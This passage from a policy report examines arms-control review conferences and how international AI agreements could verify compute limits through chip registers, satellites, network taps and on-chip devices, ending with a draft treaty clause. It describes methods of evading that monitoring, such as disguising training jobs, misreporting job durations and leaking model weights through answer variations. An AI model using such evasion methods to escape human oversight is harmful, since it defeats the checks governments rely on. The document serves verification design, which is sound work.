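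According to the same reports, Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and delegates disagreed about what the proposed group could discuss. The US president had told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention. CBW Events asked whether states would trust such a system if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. Its report also quotes a Chinese policy paper of November 2025 that calls for a binding protocol with effective verification.

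CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that by the end of the August session delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft, including almost all of the sub-paragraphs on what the verification group would discuss. But all of this agreement lapses if the whole report fails, so the high percentage doesn't mean the report is likely to be adopted. If ten disputed points remain and each has a 90 per cent chance of being settled, the chance of settling all ten is only about 35 per cent, although delegates can improve those odds by trading one point for another.

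Delegations still disagreed, among other things, about how far consensus should govern the bodies that the report would create. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) names controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as the most deeply contested subject. Transfer controls have little to do with verification, but disagreement over them can still block the verification group, because the report is a single package.

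The group had five days left, scheduled for 7–11 December in the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. Some delegates were already wondering whether to use another forum.

### One dispute can sink the whole document

According to the UN transcript of the same speech, Bencini said that the 2022 conference was still the only review conference of any convention to have ended in consensus. He presumably meant only treaties on weapons of mass destruction, because the parties to the landmine treaty adopted an action plan at their 2024 review conference in Cambodia.

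The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits his claim. Its 2015 review conference failed because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document because of passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its troops had occupied. The next review conference met in New York in April and May 2026, and Bencini's remark, made three months later, implies that it also ended without consensus. In both 2015 and 2022, governments had agreed on passages about strengthening inspections, but these were not adopted because disputes over other subjects blocked the whole document.

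The Chemical Weapons Convention's review conferences failed in 2018 and May 2023. The main disputes were over Syria's use of chemical weapons and the organization's power to say who was responsible for an attack. Members had created that power in June 2018 by a vote of 82 to 24 at a special session, not a review conference. At the review conference five months later, the same governments tried to reach consensus but could not.

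The treaty's voting rule was the same on both occasions. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may also vote at review conferences under the rules of procedure, but by custom they do not. They seem to think that a final document adopted over a major power's objections would carry little weight, which is probably right for a political declaration. The 2018 decision was different because the organization's staff could act on it without Russia's agreement. Requiring consensus is therefore most harmful when a conference produces only a text that depends on everyone's support.

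Governments under this rule often agree to keep talking. In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, considered autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument and advise whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations the month before the conference. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how members were implementing the existing convention.

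### What review conferences do achieve

VEREX and the draft protocol that followed from it would probably not have existed without the 1991 review. VEREX gave governments an agreed account of what each measure could and could not do, which is still useful to anyone designing verification for biology. Experts worked on the problem for almost ten years because a conference had given them a mandate and a reporting deadline. The 2022 conference also directed the Working Group to prepare a standing mechanism for scientific advice. By August 2026, delegates had agreed on much of its design, including that the scientists would serve as individuals and report every year.

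Reviews can also support bodies that have real powers. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that the IAEA should become better at detecting undeclared nuclear activities. The following month, the IAEA's Board took note of Programme 93+2. The Board might well have acted anyway, after the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear work, but the declaration made it harder for a member to argue that the programme went beyond what states wanted.

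Regular reviews also give governments an acceptable way to postpone a decision. A government that disliked verification could agree to a study in 1991, and it can agree to another working group in 2026. The process can still be useful, because political conditions change and a text prepared now may be adopted later. The test-ban seismologists' early work became useful in this way, but they were running a network, whereas the biological weapons experts have mostly been drafting text.

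### Has any review added a binding tool by itself?

No review conference under the biological, chemical or nuclear treaties has strengthened verification. Reviews of the biological convention have produced voluntary reports, a four-person support unit and several rounds of talks. The chemical organization gained its new investigative power at a special session, and the IAEA gained additional access through its Board and through protocols that states accepted individually.

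The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons comes closest to making review conferences a route to stronger verification. Article 8 lets a review conference itself agree on amendments and new protocols. The first review conference, held in 1995 and 1996, adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons and rewrote the landmine protocol, which now requires annual reports. Reports are a modest form of verification, and the requirement binds only the states that later consented to the rewritten protocol.

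In May 1995, a combined review and extension conference made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. This was the strongest decision any of these conferences has taken, though it was not about verification. The treaty required a decision on its future after 25 years and let a majority of members extend it without further ratification. States that wanted permanence had to offer something in return, and the declaration on stronger IAEA inspections was part of the package. The deadline and the legal decision gave members something to bargain over. An expiry date on Aldova and Brenn's missile ban would likewise give them something to bargain over when they review their treaty.

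## What AI agreements could verify now, and what existing drafts say about later tools

Governments that wanted to limit AI development could check some limits with existing tools. For others they would need several new tools, where Aldova and Brenn need only a gate scanner. How much the governments could verify now would depend on what they chose to limit and how much they let foreign inspectors see.

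### What inspectors would need to see

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write software, is called inference. The computing power used for both is called "compute" and is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

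Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so many proposals would cap the FLOP in a training run. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that regulators still rely on figures that developers report themselves.

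*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American institute RAND, divides verification between rival governments into four tasks. Inspectors would confirm that declared training runs produced the declared models, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. They would also account for the rest of the computing time at known data centres and make sure that nobody has hidden others.

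Accounting for the remaining time is exacting. A run of $C$ operations on $N$ chips, each doing $r$ useful operations a second, takes

$$T = \frac{C}{N\,r}$$

seconds. Proposals usually count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which does about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second if it trains at half its top speed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which take about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so it could fit a banned run into 4 per cent of a month. Inspectors who had accounted for 95 per cent of the chips' time could not rule it out. With a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a banned run would occupy the whole data centre for nearly four months, and 95 per cent would be plenty.

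Verifying a limit on chip holdings requires counting the chips. New chips are easy to count because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

Existing chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It found the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find more. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 in one place could finish a $10^{24}$ FLOP training run in about three hours.

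A ban on certain research is the hardest limit to check, because inspectors would have to watch people. Scher and colleagues want one because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two thirds each year. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, whom inspectors could interview. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them could try a different approach on ordinary computers without being noticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such a ban, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations.

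### Tools that inspectors could use soon

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, and can also spot substations and transmission lines. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, and think searching for data centres might work if governments were only concerned about sites with more than 50,000 chips. They would prefer to track the chips. Satellite images are also unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips or ordinary servers.

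The table combines the training times that Scher and colleagues calculate with their judgement of how easily others could find each cluster.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably still fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

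They set the threshold at 16 chips, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025, and would require every larger cluster to move into a declared facility. Two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate would let 16 chips do in 81 days what now takes them two years. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, it remains possible to watch declared chips and track new ones, but finding hidden ones eventually becomes impossible.

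Inspectors at a declared data centre could check serial numbers against a register, install cameras and watch what goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that a register and chip counts would take less than a year to set up, and joint monitoring of the entrances less than two years. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which need little preparation. It is unclear how well these three methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

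Power meters are also available, but they can't distinguish AI training from other work that draws a lot of electricity, such as climate simulations. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Software that classifies what chips are doing has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the data came from operators who weren't trying to fool it.

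### Tools that still need development

Chip-use verification means checking what chips are being used for, rather than counting or locating them. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, describe three technical ways to do it.

AI chips could log their own work and sign the log with a secret key stored in the hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could forge the signature, and a government might suspect that a rival's manufacturer had built in a back door. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 already has such a key, but that nobody outside Nvidia knows how well it would resist a state that could examine the chip in a laboratory.

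Another way to verify compliance is to tap the network cables between chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, so a device on the network could copy this traffic and check it against the work the operator declared. The device could be added to existing data centres. Engineers would still have to show that they can reconstruct a workload from the traffic, and both sides would have to be confident that the device won't leak what it copies.

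The third way is to rerun some of the work. The operator records each job in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Inspectors pick segments at random, and a small cluster that both governments trust reruns them and reports only whether the results match. By the same arithmetic as in the scanner trials, if 4 per cent of the segments are false, 74 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.3 per cent are false, inspectors would need about 1,000 checks for the same chance.

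The sampling is therefore manageable, but a cheat could still declare a genuine job, claim that it took twice as long as it did, and use the spare time for secret training. Inspectors would need to know how fast the chips could have done the job and compare this with power meter readings. They would also need to recognise code written to deceive them, and allow for the small differences in results that arise when honest operators repeat the same computation. Baker and colleagues list most of this as open research.

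A sealed box might get round some of the weaknesses of existing chips. Engineers would put a small, secure processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count operations, or stop the chip from working with unapproved partners. Scher and Thiergart gave these estimates in 2024:

| Tool | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Secure processor in a sealed box beside the chip | 1–2 years to develop, 1 year to produce and install |
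| Chips that show where they are by the timing of their replies to servers | 2–4 years |
| Packaging or seals that reveal tampering | 1–5 years |
| Equivalent security inside the AI chips themselves | 3–5 years, then more than a year to replace existing chips |

These estimates count time from when the work is funded. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security inside chips and still expected it to take two to five years. New chips might then take four more years to spread, while retrofitting existing chips might take one to two. Ansari estimates 18 months to four years to develop a way of counting operations on the chip, followed by four years for wide use. Both forecasts come from Onni Aarne and colleagues, whose 2024 report on secure chips much of this literature relies on, so they are not independent.

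By MIRI's figures, a retrofitted tool would therefore be ready in three to seven years, which could be too late for some agreements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which the world's compute keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster, which leaves the others less time to respond. In Gan's calibration, verified safety research by both sides extends the agreement to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These months depend on the model's assumptions, but on any similar schedule the parties would need to start with cheaper and cruder tools.

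### Can physical access stand in for the missing tools?

Scher and Thiergart argue that on-site inspection can often substitute for new verification technology. A foreign inspector who can walk through a data centre and see the cables does not need a chip that reports its own location. In the extreme case, inspectors can watch the operator switch the chips off.

The most useful example is a limit on communication between chips. Chips training a large model must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip answering text questions sends out very little. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would verify the cabling with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The groups could still run existing models, although perhaps not ones that handle images or video.

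This method works better under higher caps. By the formula above, one group of 128 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP on its own in about three months, but would need 25 years to reach $10^{26}$. Scher and colleagues mention slow cables as one option for enforcing their much stricter limit, which would also require smaller groups or some other check. Researchers are also learning to train models over slower connections, which would weaken the method under any cap.

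The argument depends on political conditions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement about as urgently as the United States wanted action after the attacks of September 2001. They also assume that rivals would spend billions of dollars on cheating, which makes foreign access to data centres both more necessary and more alarming. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, letting foreigners into a data centre raises the chance of detecting cheating but also exposes more to them. If they read the code, they see what may be the country's most valuable secret.

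Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Both this finding and Scher and Thiergart's seemingly contrary view can be right, depending on what the agreement still allows. If chips may only stand idle or run old models on slow cables, inspectors with cameras could do much of the checking. If companies may keep training new models just below the cap and keep them secret, governments need the unfinished tools. They also need those tools if they become worried about what a finished model is doing, such as designing better AI, because slow cables would not prevent that.

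### The draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current methods. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban training AI with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and create an International Superintelligence Agency. The drafters say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

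Under Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It*, states accept continuous on-site checks of how their declared chip clusters are used. The agency's technical staff choose and update the methods, which can include existing tools, such as inspectors and cameras, unfinished ones, such as on-chip devices, and others not listed. States therefore accept in advance tools that nobody has built. They also do this under the IAEA's safeguards agreements, but those agreements require that the tools first be shown to be feasible, and Article VII does not.

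Paragraph 3 covers the period before better tools arrive. If the agency judges that current methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that chips are not doing prohibited work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. The owner has a reason to help improve verification because the chips stay off until it improves, whereas in the Minamata case China could go on using mercury while the parties argued about catalysts.

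Under paragraph 6, the agency leads research on better ways to monitor chip use, and the states "will support" that research. The details are left to an annex that has not been written. The paragraph does not require a state to provide money, chips for trials or access to its data centres, so a state could presumably comply by sending an expert to a workshop. The agency would at least have a regular budget funded by all members.

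An Executive Council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, decides on new methods. It first seeks consensus, but after 24 hours a majority of those present and voting can decide. If all 15 vote, eight can approve a new tool, and with only the quorum of ten present, six can. The United States and China could therefore both vote against a device and still have to admit it. *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It confirms that the Council can change methods through this process, while a change to the treaty's purposes or voting rules requires an amendment that every state accepts.

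A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more. This would make its advance consent much harder to withdraw than Iran's was under the 2015 nuclear deal. Few governments with large AI industries would sign on those terms unless they shared the drafters' fears.

In an emergency, the agency's head can immediately change the FLOP caps, the cluster size or the boundaries of banned research for up to thirty days without the Council's approval, but this power does not cover verification methods. If someone found a way to defeat the cameras, the agency could order chips shut off, but it would need the Council's approval to introduce a different kind of monitor.

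### The MIRI agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a revised version in November 2025. They kept most of Article VII but changed who is in charge. The Executive Council now begins with two members, the United States and China, and each can veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the agency's staff. They reason that no AI agreement is viable without both countries and that a small council can act faster.

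The table compares the drafts on the six questions that any clause about future tools has to settle.

| | Draft on the book's website | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool? | Open list of six kinds | The same list, with remote switches that could disable chips |
| What test? | "Sufficient assurance", without numbers | The same |
| Who decides? | Technical staff propose, the Council approves | The technical body, under the Council's oversight |
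| By what vote? | Majority, if there is no consensus after 24 hours | Either the United States or China can veto |
| If nobody decides? | Old methods continue, but inadequately checked chips go off | The same, unless a Council member vetoes the shutdown |
| What must states do? | Accept the methods, switch off chips if told to, support research | The same |

The text gives every Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, which weakens the provision for switching chips off. If the body found that it could not verify what a group of American data centres was doing, the United States could apparently block that finding. China could do the same for its own chips, while every other country would have to comply. A rule barring members from voting on their own cases would fix this, if the two governments agreed to it.

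The voting rule also leaves unclear whether a new tool needs approval or only the absence of a veto. The technical body "proposes" changes to the protocols, which suggests that someone must approve them, and proactive decisions by the Council need consensus. But the commentary describes the body as deciding quickly, subject to a veto, which would mean that a new tool comes into use unless Washington or Beijing objects. The difference could matter a great deal if one of them preferred not to be seen either approving or refusing.

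Neither draft sets a detection rate, a limit on false alarms or a number of trials. The standard of "sufficient assurance" lets the technical staff respond to unexpected methods of cheating, but it also lets governments dispute every response. The protection for secrets is equally general. Sensitive sites may have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, but these sites would most need the tools still under development.

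The ban on research could also hinder testing of the monitoring equipment. The November text restricts training methods designed to evade the FLOP caps, and a team hired to defeat the equipment would have to develop such methods. The technical body could classify this work as controlled instead of banned, but the text contains no exemption for it.

Both drafts call for a review conference every three years to consider whether the agreement is achieving its purposes. The review clauses do not mention new verification technology, and three years may be too long to wait for it anyway. Scher and colleagues give a more useful timetable in an appendix, which sketches six stages as one possible path. The United States and China would begin research on verification while exchanging information voluntarily, then build prototypes, and test protocols for checking chip use during the negotiations. The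 full limits would follow in stage four. The tools would therefore be tested before any obligation depended on the results, as seismic monitoring was for the test ban.

### Other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the November agreement and the reports by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Seven would use on-site inspectors, six would use satellites, and four rely on devices built into chips. Only the November agreement would gather chips into monitored facilities.

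One of the eight is a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it includes a broad mix of inspectors, cameras, devices on and off the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and approval before training starts. It also covers whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories. The overlap among the eight is encouraging, but their authors read and cite one another, and some, including Scher, worked on more than one.

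Ansari describes a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", in which chips would stop automatically after a set number of operations. This would make much of the inspection unnecessary, but nobody has a working prototype of a tamper-proof counter, so an agreement that depended on one could not take effect at signing.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The commitments that governments announced in autumn 2026 fell far short of either draft. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange that it called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the exchange an AI dialogue. The next one was due by November. Officials could use the dialogue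 to discuss joint trials of monitoring equipment, but agreeing to talk does not oblige either side to develop, test or accept a verification tool.

Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Of these, the auditor comes closest to verification. But the accord is voluntary and involves only one government, and an auditor a company chooses would not reassure a rival state about that company's chips.

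In July, employees of AI companies called for tools to pace AI development. Article VII of both drafts would have an international agency build such tools. No such agency exists, and neither the dialogue nor the accord assigns the work to anyone.

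## Which of these clauses would work in an AI treaty

The first parties to an AI treaty would probably be the United States and China, which by November 2026 had agreed on almost nothing that inspectors could check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use their new dialogue to share practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

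In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that rules for AI-enabled weapons would be hard to verify even after five years of serious work. They judge that rules for data centres can't be verified today but could be within that time. A clause about future verification tools therefore fits best in an agreement about data centres.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a modest agreement between two countries. Each declares in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, say $10^{26}$ FLOP, and neither may carry out an undeclared one. Both can keep building more capable models, so they give up less than they would under a cap, and each gets warning of what the other is doing.

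A two-party AI treaty would differ from the older treaties in ways that make some clauses more useful and others unworkable. Both parties would have a great deal to lose from a flawed verification device. Engineers know what kind of device they need but not what it will look like. Owners replace AI chips within years, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a capable model needs. A device that monitors a rival's data centre would also operate near some of that rival's most valuable secrets.

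| Type of clause | Does it carry over? | Change needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to examine new methods | Only as a start | A budget, a test site and dates | Experts who attend every meeting and test nothing |
| Tool named now, required later | Yes | Name the task, not the design | Training methods that leave a different trace |
| Advance acceptance of what a technical body approves | Partly | A written limit on what a device may reveal | A veto inside the body, or distrust of it |
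| Duty that starts with a readiness finding | Only with a numerical test | A deadline for the finding | A party that never finds the tool ready |
| Duty that starts on a fixed date | Yes | A fallback if the tool fails | A date that passes with no working tool |
| Expert group and trials | Yes | Months instead of decades, and a paid team of evaders | A party that withholds chips |
| Review conference | Poorly | Frequent technical reviews between the political ones | Disputes over other subjects |
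| Rule for new equipment | As a supplement | Inspection of the existing stock | Old chips in hidden places |

### Should the treaty name the tool?

The best argument for naming a specific technology in an AI treaty is the test-ban treaty's requirement for xenon detectors, which justified years of work on prototypes. AI companies and chip makers would also know what to prepare for, and a government could hardly claim later that it had never agreed to such intrusive verification.

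A clause that names a specific verification technology can quickly become outdated. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers use more computing to run finished models. A device that recognises today's training traffic could then miss the activity the treaty is meant to detect. If the treaty described the device in detail, a cheating party's engineers would also know exactly what they had to defeat years before anyone installed it.

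The treaty should probably name the verification task and where the devices would be installed, for example "devices on the links between groups of AI chips that report whether a large training job is running". An annex could describe the current design, which engineers could replace without amending the treaty. If a party objected that a new design was not what it had promised, a numerical test would settle most of the argument, because any device that passed would meet the commitment. If the task itself became pointless, the governments would have to negotiate again.

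### Could a majority bind Washington or Beijing?

The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a majority of a 15-member council approve a new verification tool over American and Chinese objections. There is a fair case for this, because the countries with the largest data centres have the most to hide and the best reasons to delay, while other countries share the risks but cannot inspect anything themselves. China's resistance to a finding on mercury-free catalysts shows the risk of letting the party with the most at stake block a decision.

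But neither the United States nor China is likely to sign. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China speaks more warmly of international cooperation, but it would count how many council members were American allies. A great power that lost a vote over access to its data centres could also withdraw from the treaty, which would end inspections there.

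The objections seem decisive for a first treaty, but a treaty could keep third countries from outvoting the two powers without giving each power a veto over a tool that works. Under such a treaty, a tool that passed its test would come into use unless both governments agreed to stop it. If each government had a 22 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the other, a tool would be adopted 61 per cent of the time if it needed both approvals and 95 per cent of the time if only a joint decision could stop it. Each government would be bound by its own signature and by a test that it helped to write. This is still a lot to ask, because either government could insist on a device over the other's objection.

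### Reviews every three years

Long intervals between reviews have advantages. Operators need a year or more to install equipment, and they will be slow to invest if the rules may soon change. Each review also gives governments a chance to reopen bargains they regret.

Three years is nevertheless a long time in AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train at signature can be matched three years later with about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three years for the original training run but only 43 days for the later one. The parties could reasonably ignore such a cluster when they signed, but it would matter by the first review.

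The two kinds of review should therefore happen on different schedules. A technical panel could retest the tool and check the chip threshold every six months. Its changes would take effect unless both governments stopped them. The governments could meet every three years to discuss whether they still want the agreement. If the panel had to wait for that meeting, a dispute over export controls could delay a software update.

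### A rule for newly made chips

The nitrogen limit for ships spread slowly because ships last for decades, but owners replace chips much sooner. If they replace a fifth of their chips each year, a rule for new chips would cover half the original stock in two and a half years. If the world's compute also doubles each year, chips made before the rule would supply at most an eighth of the total after three years. Only a few plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could apply the rule there.

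Scher and colleagues reject relying on such a rule because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Of the roughly 20 million existing frontier chips, 8 million would remain after three years of steady replacement. If even 1 per cent of the remaining chips were in a hidden site and each performed like an H100, they could finish a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in about two weeks.

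A rule for new chips is still worth having because it could make the traffic between chips easier to monitor. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap that captures all of this traffic would require changes to the surrounding hardware, much of which is proprietary or packaged with the chip. Manufacturers can make those changes far more easily in new systems than in old ones, so the treaty could require every new system to have a place where a tap fits. The rule should apply according to the date a plant starts making a chip, and negotiators should set the cutoff date before they announce the rule, to prevent stockpiling.

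### How a tap could watch without spying

Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use one simple, openly published design, and that the inspected country scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit what they can send out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, extend this idea to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their device converts traffic into hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data, and sends only the hashes to the inspecting country. Optical splitters give each country its own copy of what the device sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other made.

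Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and ask the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the misreporting. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has yet tested the whole design in hardware.

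This device monitors data leaving the cluster, so it makes the results of secret work harder to smuggle out but does not directly stop the work. An operator can still get data out by hiding it in the small random variations of an AI model's answers. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. A tap meant to detect training has to sit between the chips, which is harder. Engineers could reuse the hashes and splitters, but they would have much more traffic to handle, and complete coverage could take one device per chip, or millions in all. One per rack would be cheaper but would monitor less of the traffic.

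Daley also warns that a long series of innocuous reports from a device that reveals very little can show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images and hiring records. A device that gives one yes-or-no answer a day produces 365 answers a year, and each side must assume that the other will keep them and analyse them later with better software.

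### A model clause

The clause below would belong to the agreement that Daley describes, with a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

1. *The tool.* A network tap is a device on the links between groups of AI chips. It reports once a day whether a large training job is running on chips that the Party has not assigned to a declared job. A large training job trains one model on 1,000 or more chips. An annex describes the device and explains how to count different types of chip.
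2. *Tests.* The Parties begin joint tests within three months of entry into force. Each pays \$50 million into a fund that the Panel controls, and supplies 5,000 chips of the types it uses for training.
3. *Panel.* Each Party appoints three engineers. Three more come from other states, drawn by lot from a list that the Parties agree before signature. Members serve as individuals and decide by a majority of those present. An empty seat does not stop the Panel's work.
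4. *Pass mark.* By the end of month 6, each Party gives the Panel three methods of hiding a training job. The tap passes if it misses no more than 4 of 100 day-long jobs under each method, raises no more than 4 false alarms in 1,000 days of other work, and sends out only its daily report and hashes of its records.
5. *Deadline.* The Panel reports by the end of month 24. If the tap has passed, each Party installs it by the end of month 36 in every data centre with 1,000 or more AI chips, and supplies any key it needs to read the traffic.
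6. *Stopping the tool.* Only a vote of both Parties in favour can stop or postpone the duty to install a tap that has passed.
7. *Inspections.* Until taps work at a data centre, inspectors visit it every month to count chips, check cables and select past jobs for rerunning. If taps do not work there by the end of month 36, for whatever reason, inspectors stay there permanently. If a Party misses a date in this Article, inspectors stay at its data centres from that date until it has done what it owed. Where taps work, inspectors visit twice a year.
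8. *Alarms.* If a tap reports an undeclared job, the Party has 48 hours to show the Panel what the chips were doing. If it does not, inspectors may enter at once.
9. *Second attempt.* If the tap fails, the Panel tests one improved version within 12 months. If that version passes, the Parties install it within a further 12 months.
10. *Defeated tools.* Either Party or any Panel member may report a new way of hiding a job. The Panel tests it in secret within 60 days. If the tap misses more than 4 of 100 jobs, its reports stop counting as evidence of compliance, and permanent inspections begin before the Panel announces the result. The tap keeps recording. Its reports count again when a new version passes against every known method.
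11. *New chips.* From month 12, manufacturers under a Party's control sell AI chips only in systems that have a place to attach a tap.
12. *Leaving.* A Party that withdraws gives 12 months' notice and keeps taps and inspectors in place until the notice ends.

If the tap misses no more than four jobs in 100, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 90 per cent of jobs. A tap that catches 98 per cent passes against one method about 95 per cent of the time, and against all six about 73 per cent of the time. One that catches 99 per cent passes against all six 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, four false alarms in 1,000 days show that the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent a day. Across 50 data centres, a rate of 1 per cent a day would still produce a false alarm every other day on average, so the operator gets a chance to explain before anyone sends inspectors.

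The six methods need 600 day-long trials, and the false-alarm test needs 1,000 days of other work. Ten groups of 1,000 chips could finish both in 160 days. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the 10,000 chips are worth about \$300 million, so testing the device would probably tie up far more money than designing it. Unlike the seismologists, who had to wait for earthquakes, engineers can stage training jobs whenever they like.

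Most of the trials should involve deception, as in the test set from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), where 59 of the 93 training workloads were disguised.

### The clause in four cases

Suppose first that the tap passes in month 20. The governments would have to install it even if one of them had changed its mind, and inspectors would visit twice a year instead of monthly. Both sides would gain, because the inspected operator would have fewer visits and the other country would get a report every day. Installation is the weak point, because a government could install taps that contain altered parts. Inspectors would therefore open a random sample. If 5 per cent of the taps were altered, opening 59 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

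If the tap fails, for example because one method hides 13 jobs in 100, the Panel has a year to test a better version, and both governments must accept permanent inspectors from the end of month 36. A second failure would leave the inspectors in place indefinitely. They could do useful work, such as checking that slow cables separate the groups of chips, but a government that disliked them would have good reason to fund the next device. Scher and colleagues also start with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips, and expect better devices to reduce the inspections later.

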